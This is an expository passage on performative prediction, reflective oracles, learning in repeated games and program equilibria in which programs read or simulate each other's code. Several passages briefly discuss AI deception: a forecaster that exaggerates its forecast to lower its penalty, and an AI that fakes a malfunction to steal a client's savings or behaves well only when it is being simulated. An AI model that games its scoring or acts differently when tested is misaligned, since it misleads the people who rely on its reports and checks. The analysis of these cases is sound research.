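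The argument fails if R jumps. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 or more keeps the candidate's supporters at home, so the result is 0.4, and a lower forecast brings them out, so the result is 0.6. Every forecast is then wrong. A large electorate may smooth out such jumps, because voters respond to different numbers, but a single reader with one threshold won't. Continuity can be hard to get in markets too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

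A forecaster also has to find the correct number, which requires knowing how far people will believe the forecast (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). If voters responded half as strongly, so that support was 0.3 + 0.25p, the correct forecast would be 0.4, and if a newspaper published 0.6, support would be 0.45.

The newspaper can try to find the number by publishing a forecast, observing the result and using that result as the next forecast. Starting from 0.5, it gets 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, and the distance to 0.6 halves each time. This works because a change in the forecast changes the outcome by only half as much. Suppose instead that voters prefer underdogs, and support is 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1. The correct forecast is 0.5, but a newspaper that starts at 0.4 gets 0.65, 0.275 and 0.8375, and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

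Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey performative prediction, which applies the same ideas to statistical models that influence the data they learn from. For example, a traffic service that predicts an empty road will send drivers onto it. Developers usually retrain the model on the new data and release it again. A theorem from 2020 shows that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. For the newspaper, with squared error, the theorem requires that the outcome change by less than the forecast does.

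A model is performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged. It fits the data it produces better than any alternative would, but an alternative might produce different data and fit those data better than the stable model fits its own. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and the true probability becomes

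$$R(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct if the newspaper publishes them. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast, a starting figure of 50% drifts down to 10%, and one of 70% drifts up to 90%. The newspaper could honestly publish any of the three correct forecasts, but the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

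Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can make it dishonest. Suppose a forecast of p gives the candidate a 0.3 + 0.5p probability of winning, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between p and the result (1 for a win and 0 for a loss). If the forecast didn't influence voters, the forecaster would do best by reporting its true belief. Here the honest forecast is 0.6, because it produces a 0.6 probability of winning, and its expected penalty is 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the probability of winning to 0.8 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.2, so the forecaster exaggerates to make the result easier to predict.

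Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty fails to do so in some cases where the forecast influences the outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, meaning that it doesn't match the probabilities that result from making it. When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a special rule can bring the forecast as close to honesty as we like, but no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. They are concerned with AI systems built only to make forecasts, which people have proposed as a safer design than systems that act. A forecaster that keeps adjusting to past results without considering its own influence ends up at or near a self-consistent forecast.

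Randomising can help where R jumps. In the example with supporters who stay at home, the newspaper could publish 0.5 half the time and 0.499 otherwise. The average forecast is then 0.4995 and the average support is 0.5. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always learn to do something like this efficiently, even if R is not continuous, and can pass a large collection of statistical tests. But each forecast in the example is still wrong by about 0.1. The newspaper passes only because the tests treat 0.499 and 0.5 as almost the same forecast.

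Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass all such tests and still have the largest possible error. Suppose an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 0.5, that probability is exactly right, but it doesn't help predict when the event happens, and the average squared error is 0.25. Announcing 1 would make the event certain and reduce the error to 0. Self-consistency is therefore a weak standard for forecasts, since the forecaster may have created the uncertainty it reports.

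### Two agents who predict each other

Two agents who predict each other must each work out what the other will conclude, without a published number to respond to as the newspaper's readers have. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each put down a coin at the same time. Ann wins 1 if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 if they differ.

| Ann | Ben | Winner | Who would rather have switched |
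|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Ann | Ben |
| Heads | Tails | Ben | Ann |
| Tails | Tails | Ann | Ben |
| Tails | Heads | Ben | Ann |

Suppose that both choose without randomising, predict each other correctly, and respond as well as they can. In every row, the loser would have switched, so no row is possible.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that unlimited computing power doesn't solve the problem of predicting an agent that is predicting you. If two deterministic programs each run the other's code to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program will halt wouldn't solve the problem either, because it could not in general predict programs that use the device themselves.

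Ann's best choice jumps from tails to heads when Ben's probability of heads passes one half, and Ben's best choice jumps too. The argument for a correct forecast therefore fails here, as it did for the supporters who stay at home. Game theorists repair it by allowing players to randomise when their best options are tied. If both choose heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium. But Ann is then indifferent between heads and tails, so she maximises expected utility whether she tosses a fair coin or plays heads every time. She needs some further reason to randomise with the exact probabilities that keep Ben indifferent.

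### Models of finite depth

An agent can avoid an endless regress of predictions by modelling the other agent to a fixed depth. A player of depth 0 follows a simple habit, such as always choosing heads. A player of depth 1 responds to a player of depth 0, a player of depth 2 responds to one of depth 1, and so on. The calculation always ends, and the model may describe real opponents fairly well, since they also have limited time to think.

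The table shows what happens in matching pennies if both players reason to the same depth.

| Depth | Ann | Ben | Whose prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Ben's |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | Ann's |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Ben's |
| 4 | Heads | Heads | Ann's |

At depth 5 the choices are the same as at depth 1, and the cycle continues. Thinking further therefore changes who wins but never makes both predictions right.

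In some games, players' picks do converge as they reason to greater depth. Suppose many players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If players of depth 0 pick 50, those of depth 1 pick about 33, those of depth 2 pick about 22, and the picks approach 0, the Nash equilibrium, as depth increases. Each level changes the answer by less than the one before, as in the newspaper's repeated forecasts. But if everyone else stops at depth 1, the best pick is about 22, so a player who reasons to depth 20 and picks about 0.015 will lose to one who reasons to depth 2.

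An agent needs to reason exactly one level deeper than the others. If it doesn't know their depth, it can assign probabilities to several depths and update them as it observes what the others do. But to compute its response, it has to reason one level deeper than the deepest opponent it considers. Two such agents can't each be deeper than the other, so at least one of them will fail to consider the other's actual depth.

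Simulating more levels of prediction also takes much more computation. If an agent runs 1,000 rollouts for each choice, and the opponent in each rollout runs 1,000 of its own, two levels take a million rollouts and three take a billion, unless the agent can store and reuse the results.

### Learning to predict from repeated play

Players who meet many times can learn about each other without simulating anyone's reasoning. Each starts with probabilities for the strategies (policies, in the terms used so far) that the others may be following, and updates them after every round. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who do this, know their own payoffs, and maximise their expected discounted utility. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually following, the players eventually predict the course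 of the game accurately, and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

The condition on beliefs is called a grain of truth, and a very small grain is enough. Suppose Ann gives a starting weight of w to Ben's true strategy π. Her overall forecast ζ is a weighted average that includes π, so for any sequence of Ben's moves x₁ to x_T,

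$$\zeta(x_1 \ldots x_T) \;\ge\; w\,\pi(x_1 \ldots x_T)$$

Every round in which her forecast differs from π tends to lower the ratio of the left side to the right, but that ratio can never fall below w, so her total error over the whole game is limited. If w is one in a thousand, her probability for Ben's next move will be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds on average, even if the game never ends.

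Ann learns what will happen as she and Ben actually play, but not necessarily what Ben would do if she behaved differently, because she may never see it. So the theorem guarantees only that the play will resemble an equilibrium, not that everyone will learn everyone else's strategy.

To apply the theorem, we need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other player follows. Finding a reasonably large set of this kind is the grain of truth problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If Ann is sure that Ben follows one of these, her best response is to cooperate until she thinks he is likely enough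 to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also a strategy in the set. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

Natural beliefs can fail in the same way. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives the example of two players of matching pennies who each think the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Ann plays heads with certainty if she estimates that Ben's coin has a 0.52 chance of landing heads, and tails with certainty if her estimate later falls to 0.49. Ben behaves in a similar way, so neither is tossing a coin, and both assign zero probability to how the other actually plays.

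Considering every computable strategy the other agent might use doesn't help, because a best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable. AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains a second AIXI.

### Two impossibility results

The economist John Nachbar proved that a set of strategies cannot meet four conditions at once in games like matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues state them as follows:

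- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability, say 10%.
- Consistency: each player has a nearly best response in the set.

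The idea of the proof is that Ben can turn any predictable part of Ann's behaviour against her.

1. By consistency, the set contains a strategy for Ann that is nearly the best response to her beliefs. By purity, it also contains a deterministic strategy s that only takes actions to which Ann's strategy gives more than 10%.
2. By caution and symmetry, Ben may be following the strategy that always does the opposite of s.
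3. By learnability, Ann comes to predict his choices almost with certainty.
4. A nearly best response would now match those choices almost every time. But Ann still does what s does more than 10% of the time, and whenever she does, she loses. So her strategy wasn't a nearly best response.

Each condition seems modest. Purity is the easiest to doubt, because players in this game randomise to avoid being exploited, but it holds for many familiar sets of strategies. If a program that randomises can play the game, a similar program can usually play it without randomising.

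Foster and Young reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about what the players believe or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are snacks and the players don't know each other's tastes. Suppose Ben wins chips if he plays heads against tails, and a coke if he plays tails against heads. He values the chips at 1, the coke at 1.3, and losing at 0. If he expects Ann to play heads with probability q, heads is worth 1 − q to him and tails 1.3q. He is indifferent only if q is exactly 1/2.3, or about 0.435.

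Ben's prediction depends on his starting beliefs and the moves so far. Only finitely many sequences of moves are possible by any given round, so his possible predictions over the whole game form a countable set. His tastes don't affect this set, because Ann can't see them and so can't respond to them. If chance draws his tastes from a continuous range, the probability that any prediction in the set makes him indifferent between heads and tails is zero. He therefore never randomises, and neither does Ann. But two players who don't randomise can't both predict correctly and respond well, so in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

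This version of the argument covers players who care only about the present round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who look ahead, and show that in such games at least one player never learns to predict, whatever learning rule the players use. The argument depends on exact maximisation, because a player who treated a difference of a thousandth as a tie could still randomise.

An outside observer may find the same players quite predictable on average. Suppose two people play matching pennies using a learning rule called fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the other has chosen heads so far. Their long-run frequencies approach the Nash equilibrium, even though neither player predicts the other's next move well. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, describe a process in which all players respond to one public forecast from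 a calibrated algorithm, and their combined behaviour approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria. A planner who only needs to know how much traffic a road will carry may therefore not need to predict any single driver.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for programs to predict programs like themselves. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may toss coins, and it may also consult the oracle. For any program that is sure to halt with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

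$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is yes}$$
$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is no}$$

If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probabilities.

A program can be written to contradict the oracle. It asks whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, so the oracle should have said no. If the oracle always said no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle should have said yes. If the oracle said yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should have said no. But if the oracle says yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of one half. That probability equals the threshold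 in the question, so the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

The oracle also works with other thresholds. If the program queries it about 0.3 instead of 0.5, the oracle returns yes 70% of the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

The oracle avoids contradiction partly because it never states a probability. The device with the red and green lamps could make every announcement wrong because it read an exact number, whereas a program that consults the oracle can only test one threshold after another. The program can narrow the probability down arbitrarily closely, but the oracle's answers are random at the exact value, so the program can never confirm that it has found that value and act on it.

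Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalization of Brouwer's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. The oracle's answer jumps from yes to no as the threshold passes the true probability, but the rules allow every mixture of yes and no at the jump. Allowing mixtures gives matching pennies an equilibrium in the same way.

An extended version of the rules covers programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns the remaining 0.2 to the two outputs, so it can treat the probability of 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

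An agent can use the oracle to choose between two options. If their expected utilities u₁ and u₀ lie between 0 and 1, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is more than one half. It takes option 1 if the answer is yes and option 0 if the answer is no. The answer is yes when option 1 is better, no when option 0 is better, and possibly random when they are tied. The agent never has to run the other players' programs, so it doesn't get caught in a loop.

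Suppose Ann and Ben both choose in this way, with heads as option 1. If Ben plays heads with probability b, heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b. The formula then comes to b, so Ann asks the oracle whether b is more than one half. If Ann plays heads with probability a, Ben asks whether 1 − a is more than one half. If b were above one half, Ann would always play heads, so Ben would always play tails and b would be 0, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction rules out b below one half. Both must therefore play heads half the time. Heads and tails are then worth the same to each player, so maximising utility does not require them to randomise, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

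Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. These agents use causal decision theory, so they hold the others' choices fixed while comparing their own options. Agents that treat their choices as evidence about the others may instead reach an embedded equilibrium such as mutual cooperation.

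### A set of strategies with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected and completed the solution. The solution uses a set containing every strategy that a program can follow with the help of coin tosses and one particular reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy, because a program needn't consult the oracle.

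The set also contains the best responses to beliefs about itself. We can list all the programs, and the oracle turns each one into a proper strategy by filling in any missing probabilities. A program with the oracle can then follow a mixture ζ that gives some weight to every strategy in the set, so ζ is in the set too. If a player believes that the others are following ζ, a program with the oracle can simulate the world the player faces. Such a program can also use the oracle to compare the player's options and find a best response, so that response is in the set as well. Without the oracle, the construction would fail at the first step, because no program can separate the programs that always produce a move from those that sometimes run forever.

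Wyeth and colleagues prove two kinds of convergence. The first is the kind Kalai and Lehrer had in mind, and it applies to repeated games with computable payoffs where everyone sees everyone's moves. If each player believes the others are following ζ and responds as well as possible, play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, however small the allowed error. In matching pennies, players who care very little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time, without any rule requiring them to randomise.

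The other result covers players who don't know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Ordinary Bayesian players can fail here, because they may think an action too dangerous to try and so never discover that it is safe. The theorem therefore assumes that players use Thompson sampling. Each player draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that world for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a small margin of the best response approaches 1. As before, the best response means the best from the player's present situation.

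This set does not satisfy Nachbar's purity condition. It contains a contrary strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find what program number t on the list would do and then does the opposite. If program t is deterministic, the contrary strategy has zero probability of making the same choice as program t in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the set appears somewhere on the list, so each one at some point takes an action that the contrary strategy has no chance of taking. Step 1 of Nachbar's proof therefore has no deterministic strategy s to start from, at least for the contrary strategy.

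Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because the payoffs in a computable game can't be arbitrary real numbers. Computable numbers are so few that a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being one. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities in different ways, which changes the exact numbers in ζ and can make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. This answers the objection, but it is a delicate way to reach an equilibrium, because the players randomise properly only because the oracle has adjusted their beliefs until their options tie.

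### What the players must compute and share

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's true probabilities, although no one can tell when they are close enough.

Their program goes through a list of all possible questions, considering only the first k at stage k. It looks for answer probabilities in multiples of 1/2^k, runs the programs in those questions for k steps, and rejects any set of answers that breaks the oracle's rules. It then tries to extend a remaining set to stage k + 1, and if it can't, it goes back and tries another. Since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of answers can be extended forever. But if a program runs for a million steps before it outputs 1, the search can't rule out the answer that it will probably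 output 0 until about stage one million. A player who stops the search earlier may act on that wrong answer, and the convergence theorems don't establish how well such a player will do.

A reflective oracle is weaker than a device that decides whether programs halt. A program with such a device could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself accurately enough to always do the opposite, which would be a contradiction. The oracle's random answers remove just enough information to prevent this.

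The players must also share an oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random. If the drivers consult different oracles, each will wrongly assume that the other is consulting the same one, and one may keep left while the other keeps right. A shared oracle can therefore help coordinate the drivers, as a traffic law does. Drivers with different oracles could learn from their mistakes over many meetings only if the strategies each considered possible for the other happened to include the one the other was using.

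Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is much easier to accept for an agent that predicts only itself, such as Self-AIXI, because the agent can use one oracle to model both itself and the world. The convergence results should still hold for such an agent even if the real world doesn't use an oracle, provided that the agent's set of possible worlds includes the real one.

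## When one agent can run a copy of another

An agent that has another agent's source code can predict it without an oracle by running the code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can do this by giving up some utility. Unlike the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, who always predicts what the hitchhiker will do, this player has to decide whether a prediction is worth the lost utility, and the other player has to guess whether it is being simulated.

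### Paying to see the other player's move

Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of hiring an AI system from a company called Bobble to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and find out whether it will cooperate, then hire it only if it will. The table shows gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

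| Alice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle row, Alice walks away, because Bobble would gain more by defecting if she trusted it. With simulation, the players have to randomise, as in matching pennies. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without checking, and then Bobble would want to defect.

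Suppose Bobble defects with probability d. Alice's expected gains are

$$\text{trust: } 25(1-d) - 100d \qquad\qquad \text{simulate: } 25(1-d) - 7$$

These are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 0.07. Simulating then saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is worth the $7,000 it costs. She expects to gain $23,250 − $7,000 = $16,250 either way.

Now suppose Alice trusts blindly with probability t and simulates otherwise. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not she simulates. It gets 150t on average by defecting, since it gains nothing if she catches it. The two payoffs are equal when t is 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

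On average, Alice ends up with $16,250 more and Bobble with $25,000 more than if she walked away. Alice still loses her savings about 1.2% of the time, when she trusts blindly and Bobble defects.

The old outcome also remains an equilibrium. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, simulating gains Alice at most 0.28 × 25 − 7 = 0, so she walks away. Bobble then gets nothing whatever its AI would have done, so it has no reason to change. Simulation makes trust possible here, but the players still have to settle on the better equilibrium.

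Lowering the price of simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She simulates 5/6 of the time because of Bobble's payoffs of 25 and 150, which don't depend on the price. If the price is c thousand dollars, Bobble defects with probability c/100 and Alice gains 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars. A fall from $7,000 to $1,000 cuts Bobble's defections from 7% to 1% and raises Alice's gain to $23,750. If the price is above $20,000, she walks away. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for every game of this kind. Apart from jumps at a finite number of prices, the simulator can keep the same strategy as the price changes, while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly.

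They also prove that simulation helps whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly. More exactly, suppose both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a move in advance. Then, apart from some cases involving ties, allowing simulation with a small enough reduction in payoff creates a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the old ones.

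This assumes that Alice simulates the same AI that she later hires, but Bobble might give her fake code or change the code afterwards. The AI must also be unable to tell whether it is being simulated, or it could cooperate only during tests.

### When simulation does harm

Suppose one person proposes a joint business that would be worth 100 to each partner. The second partner will keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The first partner could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. Without simulation, the first partner doesn't try, and the business goes ahead.

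If the first partner can easily simulate the second one choosing a password, stealing becomes safe and raises the first partner's payoff to 200. The second partner expects this and refuses to join, so both lose the 100 they would have made. The first partner can't fix this by promising not to run the simulation, because they would profit from running it once the money was in the account.

The ability to simulate can also hurt only the player who has it, even when simulation is free and voluntary. In the next table, the simulator chooses the row and gets the first payoff in each cell.

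| Simulator | Other player: left | Other player: right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by choosing left, whatever the simulator does. The simulator therefore chooses down and gets 2. With simulation, the other player can choose right and rely on the simulator to see this and respond with up. The other player then gets 2 instead of 1, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2. The simulator would be better off if it couldn't simulate the other player and the other player knew this.

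In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. For games in general, Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without it, so probably no fast method always works. The task is much easier in typical games where simulation uses few resources. If the payoffs are random numbers, a computer can find every equilibrium of such a game in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

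### Random choices the simulator cannot foresee

If a program uses a source of randomness that the simulator can't reproduce, such as a physical device, simulation reveals only the probabilities of its actions. For example, simulating a rock-paper-scissors robot that uses such a device to pick each move with probability 1/3 doesn't help an opponent predict its next move. But if the owner instead chooses at random between a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, simulating the chosen robot reveals its move.

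*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can eliminate the benefit of simulation. In its version of the trust game, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice, who can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate. The payoffs are again in thousands of dollars.

| Alice | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
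|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that partial trust isn't available. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it is worth 20p − 100(1 − p) to Alice, which is positive when p is above 5/6. She can't recover what she paid for the simulation, so after running it she will trust any robot above that level. Bob therefore does best with a robot that cooperates 5/6 of the time, which earns him about 33 when she trusts it, compared with 20 for one that always cooperates. But Alice then gains nothing by trusting it and is down the 2 she paid for the simulation. So she doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to send anything but a defecting robot, and she walks away.

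Alice could avoid this if she were a resolute agent that had decided in advance to reject any robot below, say, 95%. The model rules out such threats by assuming that, after the simulation, she does whatever is best for her.

Adding partial trust restores cooperation. Alice now prefers full trust to partial trust only if

$$20p - 100(1-p) \ge 10p - 25(1-p)$$

which requires p to be at least 75/85, or about 88%. Bob wants full trust, so he stops there. A robot at that level is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which leaves her something to gain from the deal.

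In equilibrium, Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Simulating saves Alice the loss of 25 from partial trust in 8% of cases, an average saving of 2, which equals the cost of simulating. She simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. On average, Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob gains about $17,200. The less risky option of partial trust therefore makes full trust possible, because Bob has to send a robot good enough for full trust to compete with partial trust.

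Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium better for both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before making its own and always picks a response that no other response would improve on for both. They also find that simulation can help when two players must coordinate on a project and trust each other, if they favour different projects and failed trust harms the simulated player enough.

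Unpredictable randomness can make simulation less useful, but it can also make simulation more useful by keeping private information safe. If the second partner in the joint business generates the password with a device that the first partner can't predict, the first partner learns from simulation only that all passwords are equally likely, so the partnership can go ahead.

### Programs that read each other's code

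In a program game, both players submit programs, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses an action. Suppose the underlying game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used for the two copies. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

A simple program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who switches to different code faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable outcome a program equilibrium in 2004, although others had described the program in the 1980s. Unlike the argument for cooperation between copies, this one doesn't require players to treat their own choices as evidence about each other,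 because submitting different code causes the other program to defect.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs that compare code can support any payoffs the players could produce by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure while the others tried to punish them. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one player could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time, but only if the other player's program always cooperates. The first player would then average 2.4 and the second 1.2. The second player would accept this because refusing would leave them with 1.

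Cooperating only when the other program's code is identical is fragile. In *49*, a podcast episode (Filan 2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program is enough to prevent cooperation. Cooperation also fails if the rule is written as "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate" in one program and "if they are the same, cooperate, else defect" in the other. Two people who write their programs separately would probably fail to cooperate.

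A program can instead search for a proof about what the other will do. One version looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too. When two copies meet, this is easy to prove, because both halves of the statement describe the same program. The proof still works if one copy has an extra space in its code, since the space doesn't change what the code does.

A more surprising version cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, rather than each waiting for the other forever, provided they can search through long enough proofs. To see why, let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If the programs can find a proof of S, each learns that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional. By a version of Löb's theorem for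 proofs of limited length, it can then prove S itself, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

1. Suppose S has a proof short enough for the programs to find.
2. Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.
3. So if S has a short enough proof, S is true.

Löb's theorem then implies that the programs will find a proof of S if they search far enough. The same reasoning leads the agent to take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to the better outcome.

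The outcome depends on which proof the program looks for. A more trusting program might cooperate unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. The argument above also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so two copies of this program defect against each other.

Researchers didn't know what would happen if the trusting program met the cautious one, which cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled this with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) and checked their results with the proof software Lean. Suppose both programs search equally far. Swapping the two programs, and swapping "cooperate" with "defect", turns a proof that the trusting program cooperates into an equally long proof that the cautious one defects. The cautious program searches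 for the first proof and the trusting program for the second, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the cautious program would cooperate despite a proof that it defects, which can't happen if the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so the cautious program defects and gets 3, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

Proof search is hard to use in practice because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program such as a large neural network. It is often much easier to run such a program than to reason about it.

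### Programs that run each other's code

The obvious simulating program runs the other program and copies what it does. This works if only one player submits it, but two such programs run each other forever. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", since a completed run proves what a program does. But a short proof can exist even when the run would never end.

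*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to stop the loop. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and does whatever that program did. When two of these programs meet, each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the average number of runs, including the first, is 1/ε, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so both players always cooperate.

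To see why neither player would want to submit something else, suppose the other program cooperates with probability p against Oesterheld's. His program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In this dilemma, a player gains 2 if the other side cooperates and another 1 by defecting, so the other player's expected payoff is

$$2\left[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p\right] + (1-p) = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

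The other program's expected payoff rises with p as long as ε is below one half. With ε at 0.05, a program that always defects gets 1.1 and one that always cooperates gets 2. The other program can't cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, but the move it copies comes from a simulation. The program reacts only to what the other program does, so two programs can cooperate without having agreed to use the same code. It can also cooperate with a program that searches for proofs.

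### Three or more players

With three players, a program that runs both of the others may never finish. Each run ends immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts two more. If h is the probability that the whole process ends, then

$$h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,h^2$$

because both new runs must end as well. The equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the process starts from zero completed runs, so it reaches only the smaller one. With ε at 0.05, it ends about 5% of the time. To be sure that it ends, ε would have to be at least one half, which would leave the programs ignoring each other at least half the time.

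Each program could instead run one other program, picked at random. This is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player dilemma where everyone can punish a defection by defecting too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game where this method fails. Each of two workers can share their output, which gives each of the three players 3, or keep it, which gives that worker 8 and the others nothing. The third player, an umpire, can take 3 from either worker and give it to the other.

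A worker who stops sharing gains 5. The umpire's fine costs 3, and the other worker can take away another 3 by no longer sharing, so preventing this takes both punishments. But if the umpire runs only one worker's program and sees it keep its output, the umpire can't tell whether that worker stopped sharing first or was punishing the other one, and may fine the wrong worker.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program set the simulation's depth before the simulation starts. The program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.7, 0.3, 0.02, the count is two, so the program is at step 2.

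1. It runs all the programs, including its own, on the sequence that starts at 0.02. These copies have a count of zero, so they act immediately.
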